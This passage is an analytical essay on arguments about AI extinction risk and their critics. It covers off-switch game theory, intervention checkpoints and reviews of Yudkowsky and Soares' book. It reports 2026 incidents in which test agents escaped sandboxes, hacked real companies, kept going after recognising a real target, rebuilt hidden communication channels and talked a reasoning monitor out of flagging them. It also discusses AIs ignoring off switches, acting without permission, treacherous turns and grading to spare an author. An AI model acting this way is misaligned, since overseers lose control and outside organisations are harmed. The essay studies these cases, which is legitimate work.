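switch itself off: 0

wait for the person: (0.6 × 10) + (0.4 × 0) = 6

The robot should wait, because the person will stop the action only when it would do harm. Being stopped in those cases serves the robot's goal, so it has no reason to disable the switch. Waiting helps only because the person's decision depends on whether the action is good. If lightning had a 50% chance of turning the robot off, waiting to see whether it struck would be worth −1, which is worse than switching off immediately.

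The robot gains less from waiting as it becomes more certain. The table keeps the same two payoffs and changes only the robot's confidence that the action is good. The last column assumes a person who makes the wrong decision one time in ten.

| Robot's confidence | Act at once | Wait for a person who is always right | Wait for a person who is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 4.6 |
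| 90% | 7 | 9 | 7.9 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 8.9 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

A robot that is certain gains nothing by waiting for a person's decision, even if that person never makes mistakes. If the person is sometimes wrong, the robot does better to ignore the off switch once its confidence passes about 95%. That can be the right decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. But a robot that is confident and mistaken will follow the same reasoning and ignore the switch when people most need it.

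Designers can't solve this by making the robot doubt everything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that a robot is less valuable when it is too uncertain about what people want, and that the loss grows when it has more actions to choose from. A company competing for customers might therefore prefer a more confident robot.

Later work found further conditions for an AI to leave its off switch alone. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) shows that when the person is not fully rational, the AI will do so only if it is uncertain about what the person wants. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) considers a person and an AI who each see only part of the situation. For example, the AI may see that a file is a useless duplicate, while the person sees only a request to delete it and would refuse. The AI may then serve the person better by deleting the file without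 permission, even if the person reasons perfectly. Giving the person more information can even make the AI less likely to wait for permission.

All of these results depend heavily on the robot wanting what is best for the person. A misaligned AI would treat a person's attempt to switch it off as an obstacle. So the game supports the claim that people could keep a working switch if they built an AI with the right aim and the right doubts, which would be an example of the alignment survival story. The game doesn't help a skeptic who thinks the switch will protect people however they build the AI.

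### Five chances to intervene

The switch is only one of several points at which people might stop a dangerous AI. Swoboda and colleagues call this the "checkpoints for intervention" argument, and reconstruct it as follows:

1. A superintelligent AI could threaten humanity only after passing several checkpoints.
2. People would have to build it, give up control of the resources it runs on, fully automate the economy, give it access to weapons of mass destruction, and fail to shut it down when it became a threat.
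3. At each checkpoint, people have an opportunity to intervene.

The argument concludes that people can prevent the catastrophe by making the right decisions.

The psychologist Steven Pinker says that if people are worried about an all-powerful, tamperproof doomsday computer, they should not build one. The AI researcher Blake Richards and his co-authors emphasise that an AI would depend on people for electricity and chips. They say it would therefore want to preserve humanity, much as people need plants to produce oxygen. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, asked whether people wouldn't notice and turn off the computers if an AI tried to wipe them out. By 2023 he was calling AI an existential risk, although he was mainly worried about people misusing it.

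Swoboda and colleagues, like many who fear AI, accept that people will have important choices to make. But people who can prevent a disaster may still fail to do it. A skeptic who is 99% confident that humanity will survive therefore needs a reason to think people will use at least one of their chances in time.

A single cause could defeat several of the five checkpoints. If each had an 80% chance of working, independently of the others, all five would fail only about 0.03% of the time. But if there is a 5% chance that an AI hides its aims until it no longer needs people, and no checkpoint works in that case, the chance that all five fail is at least 5%.

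Swoboda and colleagues think the checkpoints after someone builds a superintelligence are weak. Such a system could make money on financial markets, win people over with false identities, and hack into military networks. It could also store backups, or threaten damage if anyone tried to shut it down.

Some of this assumes too easily that the AI would win. Being very good at planning does not by itself produce a power station or a chip factory, and Richards is right that an AI would need people to run them until machines could do the work. But a hostile AI could cooperate until robots could replace the workers and then turn on humans, which Bostrom calls a treacherous turn. In the meantime, it could pay people who didn't know what it was planning.

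Swoboda and colleagues are more hopeful about stopping before anyone builds a superintelligence. That would require people to recognise the danger in advance, and everyone able to build one to hold back. Developers often fail to predict what a new model will be able to do, and their methods for explaining its inner workings can produce plausible but false accounts. In 2023 an open letter asked companies to pause work on the most powerful AI for six months, and no leading company did. A skeptic could answer that the danger was still hypothetical then, and that companies would act differently given clear evidence of it.

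### Break-ins during tests

In 2026 several companies discovered that their models had broken into other organisations' computers. In the most serious case, OpenAI was testing models on difficult hacking exercises in a network that was supposed to keep them off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the models found flaws in the network and got out. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for answers to the exercises.

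The agents were meant to work separately, but they left one another messages, shared stolen passwords and divided up the work. Most already had the answer they needed but kept going because they wrongly believed the test would also check how they had found it.

People did stop them. Hugging Face's security team, helped by its own AI agents, detected the intrusion and shut it down. OpenAI stopped the tests and delayed its most advanced training runs. In its first account, OpenAI (2026) reports that it also deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model involved. So one company did change its plans when it had clear evidence of danger, even though this set back its research somewhat. But it delayed the work instead of ending it, and it acted only after a break-in.

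Anthropic then searched its own records and eventually found four incidents, all in exercises built by an outside testing company. The models were told that they had no internet access, but somebody had left the connection open by mistake. In one exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, and continued after recognising that the company was real. The package that Claude Mythos 5 published was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems before the website's automatic security removed it.

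Anthropic first described these incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, since the models had said they believed they were in a simulation. After a longer investigation, Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had explained away strong evidence that the systems were real and recklessly pursued their tasks. One unreleased model stopped when it realised that its target was real, but when Anthropic replayed the situation, it usually carried on. Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had goals beyond the exercise or had tried to hide what they did.

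Google and Meta had similar problems with tests run by the same outside company, Irregular. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini models broke into three companies' servers in May, apparently without taking any information. *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (The Star, 2026) quotes a statement from Meta that one of its models had exploited a security flaw in an outside service. Irregular blamed a faulty test environment and said the model had not broken out of a secure one.

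The conditions were unusual because the companies had asked the models to hack and had turned off safeguards that protect ordinary users. The models were trying to complete exercises, not to take power or avoid shutdown. The incidents are therefore weak evidence that a future AI would want to harm people, but much better evidence about whether people would notice if it did.

### Noticing in time

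An incident at OpenAI partly answers Schmidt's question about whether people would notice. The company's agents first gained unintended internet access on 26 May. The security alert that led the company to stop the tests came 54 days later, on 19 July. One team had seen signs of the problem in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how serious it was. They repaired the affected software, which also erased the agents' messages. By 8 July the agents had set up a new way to communicate and were back on the internet.

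The other companies' cases are no more reassuring. Anthropic learned in August about an incident from January, and the first two victims it reached had noticed nothing. The British institute did better. Its staff ended every run within an hour of a security alert on 28 July, but the agents' unsanctioned activity had begun three days earlier. The institute also credits the maintainer who rejected the code, and says the margin between success and failure was sometimes narrow.

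Companies are improving their monitoring, and Anthropic reports that its new systems for blocking dangerous actions reliably catch this kind of behaviour. But another of its monitors, which reviews a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model's reasoning persuaded the monitor that the exercise was a simulation, so no real harm was being done, and a superintelligence would presumably be more persuasive.

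Late detection did little lasting damage in 2026 because these agents could not do much with the extra time. It would matter far more if an AI could use a few weeks to make itself hard to remove.

### Copies and the cost of stopping

Switching off one computer doesn't affect a copy of the program on another. Suppose an AI has spread to 100 computers, and people have a 95% chance of finding and erasing each copy. If those chances are independent, they will erase all of them only about 0.6% of the time:

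0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006

Copying is harder today than this suggests. The largest models need many specialised chips, so they can run in far fewer places than a small worm like Stuxnet, and the owners of large data centres can search them. None of the models in Anthropic's July report had copied itself out of its test. The skeptic's confidence in the off switch is more reasonable while powerful AI still needs a building full of expensive equipment.

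An AI might also avoid shutdown simply by being useful. *The Off Switch*, a set of lecture slides by Hadfield-Menell, lists two ordinary difficulties besides the possibility that a machine will resist. Shutdown may be expensive, and it may be hard to tell whether it is necessary. Each difficulty makes the other worse, because people want stronger evidence before they do something expensive.

Suppose an AI runs a country's payments and electricity. Shutting it down would cost £10 billion, and leaving it on would cost £1 trillion if it turned out to be hostile. The shutdown is worth the money only if the chance that the AI is hostile is above 1%:

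£10 billion ÷ £1 trillion = 0.01

If the early warning signs suggest a 0.5% chance that an AI is hostile, sensible officials will leave it running and look for more evidence, which a hostile AI would try to keep them from finding.

Governments can lower the cost of shutdown by keeping other ways to run essential services and by practising without the AI. If the cost fell to £1 billion, a 0.1% chance of hostility would justify switching it off. But spare systems and trained staff cost money every year, and officials who already believe that anyone could switch the AI off will see little reason to pay for them.

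## A 2025 book, a 2026 warning and their critics

Officials are more likely to pay for spare systems and trained staff if they and their voters think AI could be dangerous. Two events brought that question to a wide audience. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone on Earth. A year later a researcher left Anthropic and said the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by 2030. Critics responded to both by calling the idea absurd, though several also gave reasons.

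### What the book assumes

The reviewer in The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* has been debating Yudkowsky for years and agrees with about half of what the book says. The review lists three premises that Yudkowsky and Soares defend at length:

1. A superintelligent AI could destroy humanity if it wanted to.
2. It would almost certainly want something that destroys humanity as a side effect.
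3. All existing plans to prevent this will fail.

The reviewer finds two more that they rely on but barely defend:

4. In the near future, nobody can build a superintelligence without also giving it the ability to form and pursue long-term goals.
5. There is no point in waiting for more warning signs, so anything worth doing to stop it is worth doing now.

The reviewer accepts that a superintelligence could destroy humanity, and compares people who plan to contain one with five-year-olds who plan to lock a parent in a bedroom and eat ice cream. The children don't know enough to see why the plan will fail. Both before and after reading the book, the reviewer was unsure whether people could give an AI safe goals.

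The reviewer thinks most of the serious disagreement is about long-term goals. Many people imagine a much better ChatGPT that could help cure cancer without having plans of its own. The reviewer guesses that companies will build systems that are superintelligent in some ways but not in general. Someone can therefore agree that everyone would die if anybody built a superintelligence and still think nobody is likely to build one.

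The review also suggests that the danger gets so little attention because most people don't believe anyone can or will build a superintelligence, not because they are confident it would be safe. The plan sounds so ludicrous that they don't take it seriously. But anyone can check whether companies are trying. In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote that superintelligence was "now in sight". He may be wrong, but the strangeness of the goal is no reason to doubt that he is pursuing it.

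### Reviewers who disputed a premise

In *More Was Possible*, a review for Asterisk magazine, Clara Collier disputes a premise that the list above leaves out. She worries about superintelligence herself, but she doubts there will be a fast takeoff, in which AI jumps very quickly from below human ability to far above it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that humanity will get only one try at making a superintelligence safe, because nobody can learn from a failure that kills everyone. Collier answers that this is true only if a superintelligence will be so different from earlier systems that studying them teaches us nothing. If AI improves continuously, even rapidly, researchers can learn from each generation before they build the next.

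Collier complains that the book gives fast takeoff two sentences in its introduction and never defends it. Yudkowsky told her that his arguments do not depend on it, and she disagrees. Since her review, AI has advanced faster than most forecasters expected, but through a series of models that companies could study one after another. This is closer to what she expected, although lessons from weaker models might still fail to apply to stronger ones.

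Collier also notices that Yudkowsky's conclusion has stayed the same while his evidence has changed. In 2006 he assumed programmers would write an AI's code by hand and expected its values to become alien as it rapidly improved itself. Companies now train their models on data instead. The book calls this growing them and presents it as a reason to expect alien values. But a fact can't support a conclusion if the opposite fact would have supported it equally well. If the older argument about self-improvement is right, it makes little difference how companies build today's models, and the book needed to defend that argument.

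In the Lawfare review *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) asks how hard it is to align a superintelligence, whether a misaligned one would defeat humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds it.

On alignment, Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI training to evolution, which favoured people who survived and had children but left them craving ice cream. Training might likewise produce goals that nobody intended. Kraus points out that no engineer could pause evolution, test the results and make changes. On whether the AI would win, he says intelligence is not the same as power. He adds that cheap AI monitors could read a stronger system's messages, and billions of other capable AI agents might stand in its way. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that those agents might cooperate with each other and leave people out.

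We can now partly answer Kraus's question about what happens beforehand. In the book's story, an AI called Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, by the time it finishes training. Its makers do no real safety testing, and when it attacks computer networks, intelligence agencies blame human hackers. Kraus thought it seriously implausible that people would be so careless once AI was that capable. In November 2026 people used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis. By then companies were testing their models for dangerous behaviour and had traced that year's break-ins to AI agents, so Kraus was mostly right. But OpenAI took weeks to stop its agents, so people were less alert than he might have hoped.

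Kraus also objects to Yudkowsky's confidence. Yudkowsky once told the journalist Kevin Roose that he had a 99.5% chance of dying because of AI. Suppose somebody is certain to build a superintelligence in Roose's lifetime, and that Roose dies only if alignment fails, the AI can win and nobody stops it in time. To reach 99.5%, Yudkowsky would need to be about 99.8% sure of each, given the ones before:

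0.998 × 0.998 × 0.998 ≈ 0.994

A skeptic who puts the risk of extinction at 1% can be much less than 99% sure that any one safeguard will work. Kraus adds that uncertainty doesn't favour the skeptics either, because even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high.

Critics who say which premise they reject, rather than only that some premise must be false, can also recognise evidence against their own view. The reviewer in Changing Lanes' *Book Review* argued that the book never shows that a capable AI must come to want things. When the newsletter republished the review, the reviewer added that new research by Anthropic suggested this might be starting to happen. Researchers had asked models to grade transcripts. The models gave good grades about 74% of the time when told that a bad grade would lead to the author being "punished", but only 3% of the time when told that a good grade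 would. They seem to have changed their grades to spare the author. This is far from wanting power, but it is evidence about the disputed premise.

### Reviewers who found the book strange

Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* begins by calling the book's thesis an extraordinary claim that requires extraordinary evidence. That alone would be a clear case of the implausibility objection, but the review also disputes two premises.

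One objection is to the definition of intelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares define it as predicting and steering the world. Reason objects that this makes every intelligent system an agent by definition, although an economist can understand a market without controlling it. It says language models only predict. The objection is fair, but the argument still stands if "intelligence" is replaced with "the ability to predict and steer", because companies are trying to build systems that do both. Reason also says that language models cannot act in the world and that the planning parts of AI agents use traditional, interpretable techniques. This is very hard to maintain, because the agents that broke into other companies' computers in 2026 made their own plans and carried them out.

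Reason's other objection is that economies, societies and ecosystems are too complicated for anyone to predict, so even a superintelligence could not steer them as it liked. This is a good reason to doubt stories in which an AI's long plan works perfectly, but a weaker reason to expect survival, because destroying something usually takes less understanding than managing it. People have, for example, driven many species to extinction without being able to predict how an ecosystem will behave.

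Other reviewers focused on the book's style and its authors. An encyclopedia entry on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reports that Stephen Marche compared the book to a Scientology manual in the New York Times. A review excerpted in Book Marks' collection, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, criticizes the book's "weird, unhelpful parables" and its use of QR codes to link to extra notes. Watkins (2025), in *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, attributes Yudkowsky's warning to an obsession with death and a fear of a "techno-deity". The Spectator's *The end is nigh* calls the argument undeveloped and also mentions people Yudkowsky inspired, including an executive in Sam Bankman-Fried's failed cryptocurrency business.

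These are versions of Cegłowski's point about the visitors in robes. The parables and the Scientology comparison may help a reader decide whether to buy the book, but they do not show that any of its premises is false.

The Guardian's David Shariatmadari also found the book's conclusions "hard to swallow", according to the same encyclopedia entry. But he called the book clear and said anyone who cares about the future should read its arguments.

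### A resignation and an estimate of 10%

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had left Anthropic. He had previously worked at OpenAI, and he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (Welch, 2026) reports that he wrote that the people building AI sincerely think it could wipe out humanity before the decade is over.

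Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to align a superintelligence. His post had 37 million views. The next day Hinton told the BBC's Newsnight that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable".

Coxon made a claim about his colleagues' beliefs, and Hubinger's reply is good evidence for it, but neither post contained a full argument that those beliefs are true. Hubinger came closest to stating a premise when he said that Anthropic had no plan for aligning a superintelligence, which resembles the book's claim that existing plans will fail.

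Coxon gave up his job, unlike the company heads who warn about AI and keep building it. But agreement among his colleagues can look like more evidence than it is. Suppose a skeptic starts at odds of 1 to 1,000 that AI will kill everyone, and thinks each employee is twice as likely to be worried if the danger is real. Ten independent opinions would multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, and raise the probability to about 50%. If all ten employees learned the same argument from one another, their opinions might count as only one, and the probability would rise to only about 0.2%. People who work in the same offices and read the same essays are probably closer to the second case.

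### How critics answered the warning

Two days after Coxon's posts, Gary Marcus (2026) published *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, a reply to a television interview in which Coxon had said that humanity might not be here in five years. Marcus calls such scenarios "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies". He also defends Coxon against people who had called him an entry-level employee or a political operative, and he thinks Coxon was in a position to know what people at both companies believed.

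Marcus does name the step he rejects, which is the book's claim that a superintelligence could destroy humanity. The Argument's reviewer thought this was the book's strongest claim. Marcus doesn't think machines are trying to take over now or will be soon, but he accepts that superintelligence will presumably exist one day. Even if it wanted to take over and nobody could unplug it, he says, somebody would still have to explain how it would kill everyone. He says he has never seen people who fear AI do this with any sophistication, and he thinks they know nothing about how wars work.

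This is a reasonable challenge, and the RAND team's difficulty in finding a way for AI to kill everyone supports it. But the same team would not call extinction by AI absurd, and an AI could take permanent control without killing everyone. Marcus's objection is also stronger against Coxon's date of 2030 than against the book, which gives no date. He had been milder about the book a year earlier, when he advised readers "Don't panic. Don't dismiss" in a post introducing his review, *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?*

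Marcus adds that talk of doom has made AI companies richer and more powerful, because investors put in more money each time somebody warns that AI could kill us all. If he is right, people who fear AI should think carefully about what they say in public, but the effect on investment is not a reason to think that the danger is small.

The science writer Philip Ball was more concerned with how journalists had handled the story. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), he accepts that Coxon and Hubinger were sincere but complains that nobody asked Hubinger where his number came from. When CNN asked Coxon how AI might cause extinction, Coxon pointed to the recent break-in by OpenAI's models. Ball thinks the interviewer should have asked whether that was all he had. This would have been a good question, because the break-in shows that models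 can do harmful things nobody intended, but most of the steps from there to extinction still need an argument.

Ball also quotes Melanie Mitchell, who says that OpenAI had turned off the usual safeguards and accidentally left the models a route to the internet. He adds that people could have switched the models off at any time "had they been paying attention". This addresses a premise of the extinction argument, because it suggests that better oversight would be enough. But it assumes a lot to say that people will pay attention, and someone who fears AI could quote the same sentence.

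A month later, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball argued that the real answer to the warnings concerns how the debate is framed rather than probabilities. He says the AI industry has set the terms of the debate by presenting its engineers as geniuses whose creations other people can't understand, so the public assumes that whoever builds a technology knows best what it will do. His account gives a good reason to discount the engineers' authority, but it does not identify a mistake in the argument. Nor did the industry invent the argument. Ball mentions earlier warnings from Bostrom and Stephen Hawking, neither of whom ran an AI company.

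Josh Marshall makes a similar complaint about numbers in Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus*. He compares employees swapping extinction estimates to students talking late at night in a dormitory, and says most of the employees know little about the fields where they imagine the catastrophe starting. But he warns fellow critics of the industry against dismissing the whole story as a scare tactic, because that answer fits too easily with what they already think.

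President Donald Trump gave the bluntest reply on 14 September, when he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a hoax, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). He didn't identify a false premise, and the word "hoax" implies dishonesty, an accusation that even Marcus and Ball reject in the case of Coxon and Hubinger. By early November, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026), he was saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. Later that month he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that his government opposed robust regulation. His tone had changed, but his view of extinction may not have, because someone can want guardrails against hacking or fraud and still think that extinction is a hoax.

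### How much evidence an extraordinary claim needs

Reason's opening demand, that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, is a maxim that the astronomer Carl Sagan made famous. Bayes' rule shows what is right about it. Suppose the odds that a claim is true are 1 to 1,000, and someone finds evidence that is 100 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The new odds are:

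(1 ÷ 1,000) × 100 = 1 ÷ 10

Odds of 1 to 10 are a probability of about 9%, so the claim is still probably false even though the evidence was strong. The table shows the probability after evidence of different strengths.

| Odds before the evidence | Evidence 10 times likelier if true | 100 times likelier | 1,000 times likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 50% | 91% | 99% |
| 1 to 1,000 | 1% | 9% | 50% |
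| 1 to 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |

The maxim is therefore correct about what it takes to believe a claim, but it is much less informative about what it takes to act on one. A skeptic who starts at odds of 1 to 1,000 and ends at 9% can truthfully say that extinction is still unlikely, but their estimate is now close to Hubinger's.

Extraordinary evidence can look ordinary. A lottery in which players choose six numbers out of 49 has about 14 million possible results, yet people rightly believe the one they read in a newspaper. Even if the newspaper gets one draw in 1,000 wrong, it would hardly ever print these particular numbers by mistake, so the report is about 14 billion times as likely if they came up as if they didn't. By contrast, a dramatic event can be weak evidence. Suppose AI models were certain to break into other companies' computers if AI will eventually kill everyone,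 and had a 50% chance of doing so if it won't. The break-ins of 2026 would then only double the odds that it will.

The maxim also leaves open which claims are extraordinary. Reason applies it to the claim that superintelligence will kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares could apply it to the claim that people will build something far more capable than themselves and stay in charge of it. Each side can then accuse the other of failing to provide extraordinary evidence.

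Deciding which side has the burden of proof requires justifying the prior odds. A skeptic might cite failed predictions of doom, while a proponent might cite what happened to other animals when people arrived. Neither should count the evidence they used to set those odds a second time. A skeptic who starts at 1 to 1,000 because of past false alarms can't cite them again to lower the odds, and a proponent who starts high because AI is improving quickly can't cite that improvement again to raise them.

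The investor Marc Andreessen makes a related demand in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). He calls the fear of AI unscientific and asks what the testable hypothesis is and what would falsify it. Human extinction would leave nobody to report the result, but proponents can be asked for predictions about earlier stages, such as whether models will copy themselves or resist shutdown. The demand is fair, and it also applies to Andreessen's own claims that AI has no goals because it is not alive, and that it will no more come alive than a toaster will.

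That objection targets a specific premise, and Yudkowsky and Soares have an answer to it. Kraus describes their example of Stockfish, a chess program that defends its pieces, sets traps and wins. They say that it "wants" to win only in the sense that it behaves that way, and that an AI would not need to be alive or to want things in any stronger sense to be dangerous.

Andreessen spends much of the rest of his argument calling AI risk an apocalypse cult. In critical notes on Andreessen's essay, the writer Alan Jacobs says that shouting "you're in a cult" does not answer whether AI will kill us all. Jacobs himself sees no plausible scenario in which it would.

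### The premises behind both sides

Koçak and colleagues studied guests on Lex Fridman's podcast, and their study gives some idea of how often skeptics name a premise when they have hours to talk. In the September 2026 version of the study, first released in December 2025, AI models split each guest's reasoning into five kinds of premises: definitions, present facts, forecasts, claims about causes, and values. The models then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments and looked for the disagreements that the others followed from.

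On existential risk, about 40% of these basic disagreements were about causes and 26% were about forecasts. The most common optimistic arguments were that nobody has a credible way to build superintelligence soon, and that AI lacks dangerous drives because it comes from human design rather than evolution. Each is a reason to reject a specific premise of the extinction argument.

The study compares Yann LeCun, an optimist, with Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks people can never guarantee control of a superintelligence. Both regard extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and he points out that people have always found countermeasures to new technologies. Yampolskiy replies that countermeasures come after a first failure, and that extinction would leave nobody to develop them. Collier and the book disagree in much the same way. Two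 kinds of evidence could help settle the dispute: how suddenly AI improves, and whether safety methods that work on one model also work on the next.

The study probably makes skeptics look more articulate than they are. About three-quarters of the conclusions, across all the topics, depended on at least one unstated premise. The AI models supplied these premises on the assumption that the speaker had a coherent argument. If a guest simply found extinction too incredible to believe, the models might have supplied a premise anyway.
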